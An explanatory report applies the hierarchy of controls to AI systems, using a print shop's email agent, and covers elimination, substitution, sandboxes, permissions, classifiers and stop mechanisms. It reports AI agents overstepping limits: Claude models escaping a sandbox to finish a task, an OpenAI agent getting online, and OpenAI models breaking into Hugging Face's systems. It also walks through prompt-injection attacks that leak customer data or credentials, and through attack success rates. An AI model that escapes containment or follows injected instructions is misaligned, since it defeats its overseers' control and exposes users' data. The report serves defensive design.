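**A human approval step** holds an action until someone agrees to it. The hold is also an interlock, but it gives no protection if the approver accepts every request, even when the mechanism works as designed. The step therefore belongs with administrative controls, like a permit that a supervisor signs. Published lists often put it elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* groups it with limits on an agent's tools, as an "architecture-level" control. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) includes it in the same register as requirements to use verified software. Each grouping is reasonable for its purpose, but the controls listed together are not necessarily equally reliable.

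The traditional boundary concerns only whether a control depends on people, but for AI it also matters whether the control depends on the model. A sandbox depends on neither once someone has set it up correctly. An instruction in the system prompt to ask before deleting files depends on both, because the model has to ask and the person has to answer sensibly. The deployer can improve this by having ordinary software hold every deletion for approval, so the model no longer has to ask.

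| Control | Level | Depends each time on | Disputed placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using an agent for the task | Elimination | Neither | No |
| Taking away an agent's ability to delete files | Elimination | Neither | Yes: engineering, if the hazard is the agent |
| Read-only copy in place of a live database | Substitution | Neither | Yes: engineering, if the hazard is the agent |
| Sandbox | Engineering | Neither | No |
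| Filter with a fixed list of approved addresses | Engineering | Neither | No |
| Filter that uses a second model | Engineering | A model | Yes: less firm than a physical guard |
| Refusal training | Engineering | The model | Yes: substitution, if it means switching to a safer model |
| Automatic backup | Engineering | People, to restore the data | Yes: Wayne excludes recovery |
| System prompt | Engineering | The model | Yes: resembles an administrative rule |
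| Typed confirmation | Administrative | People | Yes: Wayne lists it under engineering |
| Human approval step | Administrative | People | Yes: some lists treat it as technical |
| Alerts that staff must answer | Administrative | People | Yes: Schwab calls them partly protective equipment |
| Usage policy or training course | Administrative | People | No |
| Password manager | Protective equipment | People | Yes: also a piece of software |

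Disputes over which of two neighbouring design levels a control belongs to matter little, since there is almost no evidence on how those levels should rank. Disputes over whether system prompts, typed confirmations and approval steps are engineering controls matter more, because a company that counts any of them as one may stop looking for a better control.

### Whether protective equipment has a counterpart

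Wayne finds protective equipment the hardest level to transfer. A respirator is a separate object between the worker and the vapour, but anything between a person and software is usually more software. It is also unclear who should wear the equipment when the aim is to protect a database from a person. Wayne's best examples come from security, where password managers and secure browsers protect the people who use them. Another example is a red background for the live command window, though this could equally count as a warning.

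WorkSafe Saskatchewan has stretched the category of personal protective equipment (PPE) by applying the hierarchy to psychological hazards such as burnout and renaming the bottom level "PPE/promotion". For AI, a tool that a user runs to check a system's citations is a better candidate for the category than a sceptical attitude to chatbots, because the user chooses the tool, carries it from one system to another and has to remember to use it. The employer would have to produce a sceptical attitude through training, which is already an administrative control.

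The idea of protective equipment is even less helpful for workers under algorithmic management. *Protecting workers from Algorithmic Management* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) proposes four protections: autonomy over decisions, control over the pace of work, transparent feedback and a human presence in the process. The employer has to provide these through the system and the job. For most AI deployments, treating the bottom two levels of the hierarchy as one is simpler, as Jensen's three-rank version already does.

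### Hazards that arise between the parts

The hierarchy developed around hazards with a clear source, such as a drum or a blade. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work Dobbe applies to AI, instead defines a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to an accident in the worst circumstances. An accident can then happen even when every part works as its designer intended, so making each part more reliable is not enough to prevent accidents.

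Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Its developers may adjust the model until its outputs meet a fairness measure. If police already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, they may still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version of the model. Changing the model alone cannot prevent this.

The print shop could have a similar problem with its email agent. Suppose the agent reads incoming messages, looks up customer records and sends replies. Each ability is useful, and none is especially dangerous alone. Together, they could let a stranger get the customer list by emailing the agent hidden instructions to send it. Someone who examined the abilities one at a time could easily miss this hazard.

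Once the shop has identified the combination, it can still use the hierarchy. It can remove the agent's access to customer records, restrict each lookup to one customer's record, or ask an employee to read every reply. The usual reasons for considering these options in that order still apply. But the shop can't assume that a high-ranking control on one part makes the whole system safe.

Leveson and Dobbe also favour fixing the system over blaming operators, which is consistent with the hierarchy. In the Uber case, the test driver had been looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak supervision and its lack of measures against complacency. Dobbe argues that checklists and stricter procedures alone don't achieve high levels of safety, and that engineers need to design the system and its surroundings to prevent human error.

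Dobbe lists four conditions for anyone, or anything, that controls a process. When the control is a person who approves an AI agent's actions, that person needs to know what must not happen, be able to stop it, see what the agent is about to do, and understand how the system works. A deployer who can't meet these conditions has little reason to expect much from the approver.

Wayne thinks software is especially suited to engineering controls because developers build every interface and can change it easily. One company turned a rule against releasing new versions at busy times into a few lines of code that blocked the release unless someone overrode the block. Leveson is less optimistic and warns of a "curse of flexibility", in which the absence of physical limits lets software become too complex for people to understand. Wayne's argument fits a short script better than it fits a language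 model, which is a reason to put simple controls outside the model where possible. These controls still need maintenance. Leveson expects systems to drift towards higher risk over time, which could happen if the shop's staff kept widening the agent's permissions to save themselves work.

### What published frameworks propose

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of 2,206 measures from 47 documents published between 2018 and 2026. It classifies the measures by aim, by how they bring about change, and by who should act, among other things, but not by level in the hierarchy of controls. It covers what the documents propose, which may differ from what organisations do or what works.

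*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller collection, gives a rough idea of the mix. It classifies 831 measures from 13 documents, with 36% as operational processes, 30% as governance and oversight, 21% as transparency and accountability, and 12% as technical and security measures. The remaining 2% fitted no category. Some of the operational measures, such as restricting access or releasing a system in stages, may also be design controls. Adding these two groups to the technical measures brings the total to 132, or 16%.

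Not all of the other 84% depend on users' behaviour. About 30% of all the measures concern risk management or testing and auditing, which are mostly ways to find hazards and choose controls, like measuring the vapour in the print shop's air. The count also depends on how finely each document divides its advice, and two government documents supplied 45% of the total. Still, these frameworks clearly contain more advice on how organisations should manage AI than on what they should build into it. They also contain little for ordinary users, and none of the 23 subcategories is specifically about training them.

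Many of the measures are listed without the risk they address, and four of the 13 documents didn't link any measures to risks. Without that link, nobody can tell whether a higher-ranking control was available. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri et al.) recommends asking companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. Of the world's 100 largest listed companies, 32 had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk.

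## Elimination and substitution: not deploying, removing a capability, or using a safer system

For an AI system, elimination is possible at three scales, which the print shop's email agent can illustrate:

- No system: the shop's staff answer the emails themselves.
- No such use: the agent tells customers when their orders will be ready, but never handles complaints.
- No such capability: the agent handles every email but has no means of deleting files.

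Governments can eliminate uses too, as the EU's AI Act does by banning some outright.

For substitution, the shop could replace a general-purpose model with a narrower one that only sorts emails by topic, or use an ordinary price calculator for the quotes. It could also have the agent work from a read-only copy of the order database.

A measure counts as elimination if it removes a capability completely and the deployer installs no replacement. Withdrawing the agent's permission to change the live database is elimination. Making a read-only copy for the agent is substitution, because the deployer now has a second database to maintain. Leaving the agent a weaker form of the capability is also substitution, because a less dangerous system has replaced a more dangerous one. If the capability remains at full strength behind a barrier, such as a sandbox, the barrier is an engineering control.

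The distinction between elimination and substitution matters because they fail in different ways. People who lose a tool may look for it elsewhere, and a substitute may have its own hazards.

### Ending a use: Character.AI

In October 2025 Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives the same date. Families had filed a growing number of civil lawsuits over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

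The company ended the use for a whole group of people rather than adding another warning. It also promised teenagers other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters, which is substitution. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. The limit reduced exposure, as rotating operators at a press does, but software enforced it.

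But adults can still chat with the characters, so protecting minors depends on the company's ability to tell who is under 18. A 15-year-old who passes for an adult has the same exposure as before. For the service as a whole, the change therefore works as an engineering control, with an age check as the barrier. Bloomberg Government reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, but that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages. Character.AI could have avoided this problem only by ending open-ended chat for everyone, including adults.

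### Withholding a system: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the main reason was its skill at hacking. Without human help, the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that were unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic let selected organisations use it, but only for defending software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access.

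For the public, withholding the model was elimination at the largest scale, because they had no system to use. But the model still existed, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported later in April that a group of unauthorised users had reached the model. The group, which included a worker at an Anthropic contractor, guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They had apparently not used it for cyberattacks. Withholding a model is therefore an engineering control that restricts access, combined with rules for the people who have access. To eliminate the hazard, Anthropic would have had to delete the model or never train it.

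The restriction was also temporary. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model describes two versions with identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, adding classifiers (programs that sort text by topic) to Fable 5 to detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier detects one in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user.

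This arrangement substitutes one model for another, one request at a time. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, so the replacement seems to lower the hazard. But the substitution happens only when a classifier recognises the request, so it is only as reliable as that engineering control. Anthropic considers its hacking safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

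Substituting a safer model also takes away some useful ability. Fortune (2026) reported that in Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, and that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first. To launch sooner, it had chosen to make the classifiers catch as much as possible and improve their precision later. The 95% figure is an average, and the effect differs greatly between users. Someone planning restaurant menus would lose nothing, while someone who tests software for security flaws might lose the better model for much of the working day.

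### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data is meant to stop a model from acquiring a dangerous capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. It used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, and did not measure the ability to make a weapon.

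The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strict version removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. These were nearly half of the total, so the strict filter evidently discarded a lot of ordinary science. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

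O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. When the filtered models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. But they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

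More impressively, the filtering held up well when the researchers tried to undo it. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on new text. The researchers fine-tuned their models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, is meant to scramble a model's processing of harmful material. It soon stopped working even when the new text was unrelated to biology, while the filtered models were unaffected.

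The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which is not much computing in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues think the right text would be harder to get than the computing power, since the harmless research collection they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000.

Filtering removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it. A filtered model answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search tool might look up what its developer had left out. Adding circuit breaking mostly stopped filtered models from using supplied passages, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model's help.

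Filtering also appears to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which developers filtered out toxic and other harmful text. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. Their own models had only 6.9 billion weights, and commercial models can have several hundred times as many.

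### Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is a case of elimination

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model, targeting a skill instead of a body of facts. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

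Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

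A model that solves 81% of such tasks can still hack, so this is not elimination. The cuts lowered the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They matter even less to an attacker who has several flaws to try and needs only one to work. With two flaws and independent chances of success, the chance that at least one works falls from 99% (1 − 0.095²) to 96% (1 − 0.19²).

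The case fits substitution better, since Moonshot released a somewhat weaker model instead of the stronger one it could have released. Whether the public was safer depends on what the released model is compared with. It was less dangerous than the stronger version, but much more capable of hacking than K3, which people could already download. In Moonshot's defence, Constantin notes that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Someone who already had that model would gain little from K3.1 Pro, at least on this test.

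Results may differ for longer attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, although neither model completed the hardest one. In November, anyone could therefore download roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners in June. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of not pushing the limits of open models. K3.1 Pro may well have met Maier's weaker version of that aim, which is that open models should not overtake the best closed ones.

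One likely reason the cuts achieved so little is timing. Moonshot AI made them in the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking could remain.

The other reason is that hacking relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. According to Maier, the company attributed the model's growing hacking ability to security material in its general data and security exercises in its later training. But the score rose almost 48 points over K3 even after Moonshot had removed both. Unless the filter missed a great deal, most of the improvement came from something else, probably better programming skill. If so, filtering from the start would help less with hacking than it did with virology.

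### When the hazard is the useful capability

The most serious objection to applying elimination to AI is that a dangerous capability can be inseparable from a useful one. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's strength in security "a direct result of that broader capability", because a model that understands complex software well enough to repair it can also find its weak points. Jensen's point about saw blades applies here too, since a model that could not find flaws would be less useful to the people who fix them.

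The objection is strong for developers of general-purpose models, but much weaker for most deployers. The print shop doesn't need hacking skills. It can't remove them from a model, but it can give its agent no way to run programs, and its customers won't notice. It could also choose a model that only sorts emails. A deployer usually needs a small part of what a general-purpose model can do, so it should start with the task and justify each capability it adds.

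Developers can also remove a capability for most users while keeping it for trusted ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering sensitive knowledge out of a model and storing it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can consult. Other users then get a model without the hazardous knowledge, and the developer has only one place to guard. This works only while the developer controls both the weights and the database.

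Withdrawing a capability also removes its benefits. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it denied a powerful tool to attackers but also to every software maintainer outside the 50 or so chosen organisations. The argument for withholding it is that the chosen defenders get a head start on repairs. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

However, the head start is short. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a July estimate from the AI Security Institute (AISI) that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. After testing K3.1 Pro, AISI found that the gap had broadly held. A five-month delay is very valuable if repairing a flaw takes two months, but if it takes a year, most of the flaws will still be open when attackers can download a similar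 model. Withholding a model gives other controls time to take effect, and a developer that relies on it should be able to explain what it expects to happen in that time.

### Displacement after a ban

Displacement occurs when a control blocks a risk in one place and the risk moves elsewhere. An employer that bans chatbots has not eliminated the hazard, because staff can still use them on their phones. The ban is an administrative control because it is a rule. Blocking chatbots on the office network adds an engineering control, but only for that network.

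Banning an AI tool can increase total risk if staff switch to unapproved tools. Suppose an unapproved tool carries k times the risk of an approved one per use, perhaps because staff paste customer details into personal accounts that the employer cannot see. If a share s of the use continues on such tools after the ban, the total risk is s × k times what it was before. If k is 4, a figure chosen for illustration, the ban reduces risk only if it stops more than three quarters of the use. An employer can roughly estimate s by counting visits to outside chatbots on its network before and after the ban, and by anonymously surveying staff about chatbot use on their phones.

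By the same calculation, a ban makes sense if the old tool was no safer than what staff would find for themselves. In that case k is about 1, and stopping even some of the use reduces risk. A ban also makes sense if a task is so dangerous that the employer wants nobody to use AI for it, and few people are tempted to.

Developers' restrictions can also displace risk. If Fable 5's classifiers block someone's hacking request, that person can download K3.1 Pro, and a teenager who can no longer chat on Character.AI can try another service. But displacement is rarely complete, because some people give up and others find something less convenient or less capable. A developer can fairly say it is responsible for its own product, but it shouldn't count all the blocked use as prevented harm.

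Employers usually remedy this by combining elimination with substitution, banning one tool and offering an approved one that does most of what people wanted from it. The needle studies suggest that this approach has a limit, because the safer devices worked best where the old ones were gone, and an employer cannot remove access to every other chatbot. The approved tool therefore has to be good enough that people prefer it.

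### Substitutes with hazards of their own

Safety specialists call it a regrettable substitution when a replacement turns out to be as harmful as the original, as happened with carbon tetrachloride. The obvious substitute for an AI model is an older or weaker one, which can do less damage on purpose but may be easier to fool.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for resistance to prompt injection. In the company's tests of whether models behave as intended, Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 and ahead of every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. A print shop that chose a much older model to avoid hacking skills could therefore get an agent more likely to obey instructions hidden in a customer's email. That would be a bad trade for the shop, because strangers email it every day and its agent has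 no means of hacking anything.

The pattern is not uniform, though. On tests of attacks against coding and computer-use agents, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. A more capable model's mistakes can also be worse. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had trained by almost every measure, but warned that its rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because it was so capable. Either the more capable or the less capable model could therefore be the safer choice, depending on what the deployer lets it do.

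Fixed software avoids prompt injection because it doesn't follow instructions written in ordinary language, so an email can't make a price calculator send out the customer list. But the calculator can't detect unusual jobs. If its menu lacks the right paper, it may quote the wrong price to every customer who wants that paper until someone notices. A read-only copy of the order database may be out of date, so the agent could tell a customer to collect an order that the shop has since cancelled. The copy also gives thieves a second place to steal customer records from.

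None of these is automatically a reason to keep the original system. A wrong quote is usually easier to correct than a leaked customer list. But the shop should test the substitute on its own work before switching. It could take a hundred old emails, add hidden instructions to ten, and run both the current agent and the proposed replacement on all hundred.

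## Engineering controls: limits built into the system and its surroundings

The print shop's email agent has to read messages from strangers, look up orders and send replies. The shop can't eliminate those abilities and still use the agent, but it can put engineering controls around them. For an agent, these controls are mostly ordinary software that runs outside the model.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes the aim as capping the "blast radius", the damage an agent could do if something went wrong. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access has made the worst possible failure more damaging. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there.

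### How the main kinds work

A sandbox usually works through the operating system. Programs must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and it checks each request against the sandbox's rules. The same rules apply to any program the agent starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why this is better than having the agent's own software check each command. That software can inspect a command before it runs but cannot control what the command starts afterwards.

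Simpler sandboxes share the core of the computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let a program out. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, is harder to escape. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox on the user's computer that lets it read files but write only in the project folder, and that blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to write but not delete. The print shop might choose the last option for its archive of old jobs.

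The systems an agent uses can enforce limits on its permissions. If the shop gives the agent its own account on the order database, the database blocks any action that account isn't permitted to take. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise that an agent should only be able to retrieve records that the person it acts for could open. Software should apply this limit before the records reach the model, because the model can't reveal records it hasn't received.

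Passwords and digital keys need similar limits. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or none and adding only those the current task requires, preferably keys that expire soon. Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a temporary key for each session.

Network restrictions route an agent's traffic through a program that blocks any destination not on an allowlist, a list of approved addresses. They can stop stolen data from leaving even when another control has failed.

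Spending limits need a program that checks each action before it happens. *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example from a Google paper in which the program blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. That rule alone would let an agent make fifty $99 purchases without asking anyone, so the shop would also want a daily limit. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time. If the agent can send 30 emails an hour and someone checks its work every two hours, a fault can produce at most 60 bad emails between checks.

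Output filters can remove personal data from what an agent produces. A fixed rule can find most card numbers by their format, but recognising a confidential remark takes a classifier. Anthropic also inspects incoming material, such as web pages and tool results. This adds delay, but checking the logs later may not help, because once hidden instructions have misled an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised action.

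Automatic stops suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold. Guidance summarised by Help Net Security recommends suspending the agent without waiting for a person to confirm. At the same time, other software can cancel the agent's keys, block its network access and save its current state for investigators.

### OpenAI's central stop

OpenAI had good reason to improve its automatic stops. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training got online through a gap in its sandbox's network filtering. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

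In November the company described its revised safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They include a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system sends the identifier of the suspect job to Control Room.
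2. The job makes its next request for output from the model.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request.

The delay arises because that software temporarily stores the results of earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests until Control Room is working again. Similarly, a lift's brake needs power to stay off, so it engages if the power fails.

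日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that the stop works even if a researcher hasn't built one into an individual program. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. In the September incident, Control Room would not have shortened the 12 minutes before the alert, but it could have cut the next two and a half hours to the time needed for a decision, plus 35 seconds.

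The system also covers only OpenAI's research computers. The company told 凤凰网 that it has other ways to shut down its public services. Stan reports that experts have doubts about simple "kill switches" for large models, which run in data centres around the world that their developer may not fully control. A central stop cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

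### Applying NIOSH's criteria

According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original design. All six kinds can be built in from the start, although a deployer will often have to set the limits. The table applies NIOSH's other four criteria.

| Control | Blocks the hazard at its source | Resists tampering | Needs little user action | Leaves the work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
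| Sandbox | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't edit its settings | Yes, after setup | Not when a task needs outside files |
| Limited permissions and credentials | Yes | Yes, unless staff widen them | Yes | Not when a task needs more access |
| Network restrictions | No, they act as data leaves | Depends on the filtering program | Mostly, but someone must update the list | Not when a task needs a new site |
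| Spending and rate limits | No, they cap the loss | Yes, if they count the total | Yes, below the limit | Not on unusually busy days |
| Output filters | No, they act at the exit | Fixed rules more than classifiers | Yes | Not when they block harmless text |
| Automatic stops | No, harm may have begun | Yes, if a breakdown also stops the agent | Yes, if no one has to confirm | Not after a false alarm |

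NIOSH's criterion about tampering concerns users, but an AI agent, unlike a hazard such as solvent vapour, can also interfere with its own limits. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. NVIDIA recommends that agents never be able to edit their own configuration files, even with the user's approval.

The last column matters because people tend to remove controls that get in the way of their work. If an allowlist blocks the paper supplier's website every week, someone at the shop will eventually approve far more websites than the agent needs.

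### Fixed limits and model-level defences

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes deterministic from probabilistic controls. A deterministic control applies a fixed rule, such as a list of approved addresses, so the same request always gets the same result. Probabilistic controls include classifiers that screen for signs of an attack. Anthropic groups classifiers with training and system prompts as defences of the model, which affect only what an agent tends to do.

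These defences can be very good. On an external benchmark of prompt injection, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt between them, the success rate rose to 5–6%. An independent 0.1% chance on each attempt would give about 9.5% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.999^100). The difference may just be rounding, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%.

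A 0.1% failure rate matters more when someone is trying to cause the failure. Suppose the shop's agent handles 50 emails a day and makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of them by chance. The shop can expect one such mistake every 20 working days, and half as many if the developer halves the rate. An attacker with the same 0.1% chance per attempt needs 1,000 attempts on average, and halving the rate raises this to 2,000. If emails are free and nobody notices the attempts, this only slightly delays the theft of the customer list.

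Attackers also choose what to aim at, whereas a chance mistake may do little harm. And they can try many targets. If an attacker sends 100 emails to each of 20 shops and has a 5.5% chance of getting into each shop, the chance of getting into at least one is about 68% (1 − 0.945^20), assuming the shops' results are independent. They may not be if the shops all use the same model, because an email that works on one may well work on the others.

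One reason to add defences that can't offer guarantees is that they give other controls time to work, though Willison questions whether such defences are worth adding. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that the shop notices the attacker and blocks them permanently. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked. That chance would be higher if the attacker could return from another address, but the model's defences would still make the attack slower and easier to notice.

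Another reason is that a fixed rule can't check everything. It can ensure that replies go only to customers, but it can't detect rude or wrong replies. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that deterministic controls alone may not give the desired balance between security and usefulness.

Classifiers miss some actions they should block and block some they should allow. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide which commands can run without the user's approval. It misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 10 of 1,000 commands are overeager, it will stop about eight of them, let about two through, and block about four harmless ones. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox for extra protection.

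Model-level defences are weakest when a harmful instruction seems to come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task. The prompt included an instruction to send secret credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The defences are designed to catch actions that go against the user's wishes, but the user had apparently asked for this action. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

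Fixed limits can fail, as the solvent tin's did when its spring broke. A gap in a network filter may let through traffic that the filter should block every time until someone closes the gap, so the shop needs to test the filter regularly.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent is most likely to leak data when it has access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources, and a way to communicate with the outside. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum discusses a proposed design rule that no agent should have all three at once. An agent that lacks one of them either has no private data to leak, reads no content through which a stranger could give it instructions, or has no way to send the data out.

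The rule doesn't depend on anyone recognising a malicious email, so it works at night, during the Christmas rush, and even when the model mistakes the hidden instructions for legitimate ones. However, someone has to check the combination again whenever staff connect the agent to another service.

The print shop's agent has all three capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum suggests several remedies for an email agent, such as accepting messages only from trusted senders, limiting its access to the inbox, or allowing replies only to approved recipients. The shop wants to hear from new customers, so it would lose business under the first remedy. Instead, the shop could have ordinary software look up only the sender's orders and address the reply to the email address on file. A stranger could still fool the agent, but couldn't get anyone else's details. Someone who forged a customer's address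 would only cause that customer to receive an odd email.

Another approach is to divide the work between two agents. One reads the email and passes on an order number and a question type, and the other looks up the order. Anthropic notes that this can isolate untrusted content, but warns against trusting the first agent's output just because it comes from inside the system. If the first agent can pass on any text, it can pass on the attacker's instructions. The two agents then have the same combination of capabilities as one, so the rule should apply to the whole chain.

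A more precise method, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. In the shop's case, an incoming email could supply an order number but not choose who receives the reply. The Frontier Model Forum considers this a deterministic guarantee because a fixed program enforces the policy without trying to detect attacks.

The three-capability rule mainly protects against leaks. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send data out, because instructions hidden in an email could make it delete everything. The shop has to address that risk with permissions and backups.

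### How boundaries have failed

In Anthropic's experience, widely used security components held up, while the parts it built around them had flaws. This makes sense, since attackers and researchers have tested the standard components for years. In three cases between mid-2025 and January 2026, Claude Code acted on material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making the software wait for the user's answer.

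Overly broad permissions caused a different failure. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to one of Anthropic's own addresses, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's files to a stranger through that address, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but now thinks of it as permission to use every function available at those destinations. The print shop could make the same mistake by approving a file-sharing site so that its agent can download customers' artwork, since the agent could then also upload files there.

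OpenAI had a more serious failure in July 2026, when several of its models got around their controls during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a boundary around the whole network. It also has its strongest models continually try to get through these barriers, and monitors all their output during research.

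Several barriers are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If three barriers each failed 1% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would fail at once only one time in a million. But if all three rely on the same service, a fault in that service can open them all. After the September incident, OpenAI added new blocks in two independent layers.

### What isolation hides

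Isolating an agent can also prevent security staff from seeing what it does. Many companies run monitoring software on every computer to detect signs of an attack. Corporate customers evaluating Cowork found that this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic has so far responded by letting administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

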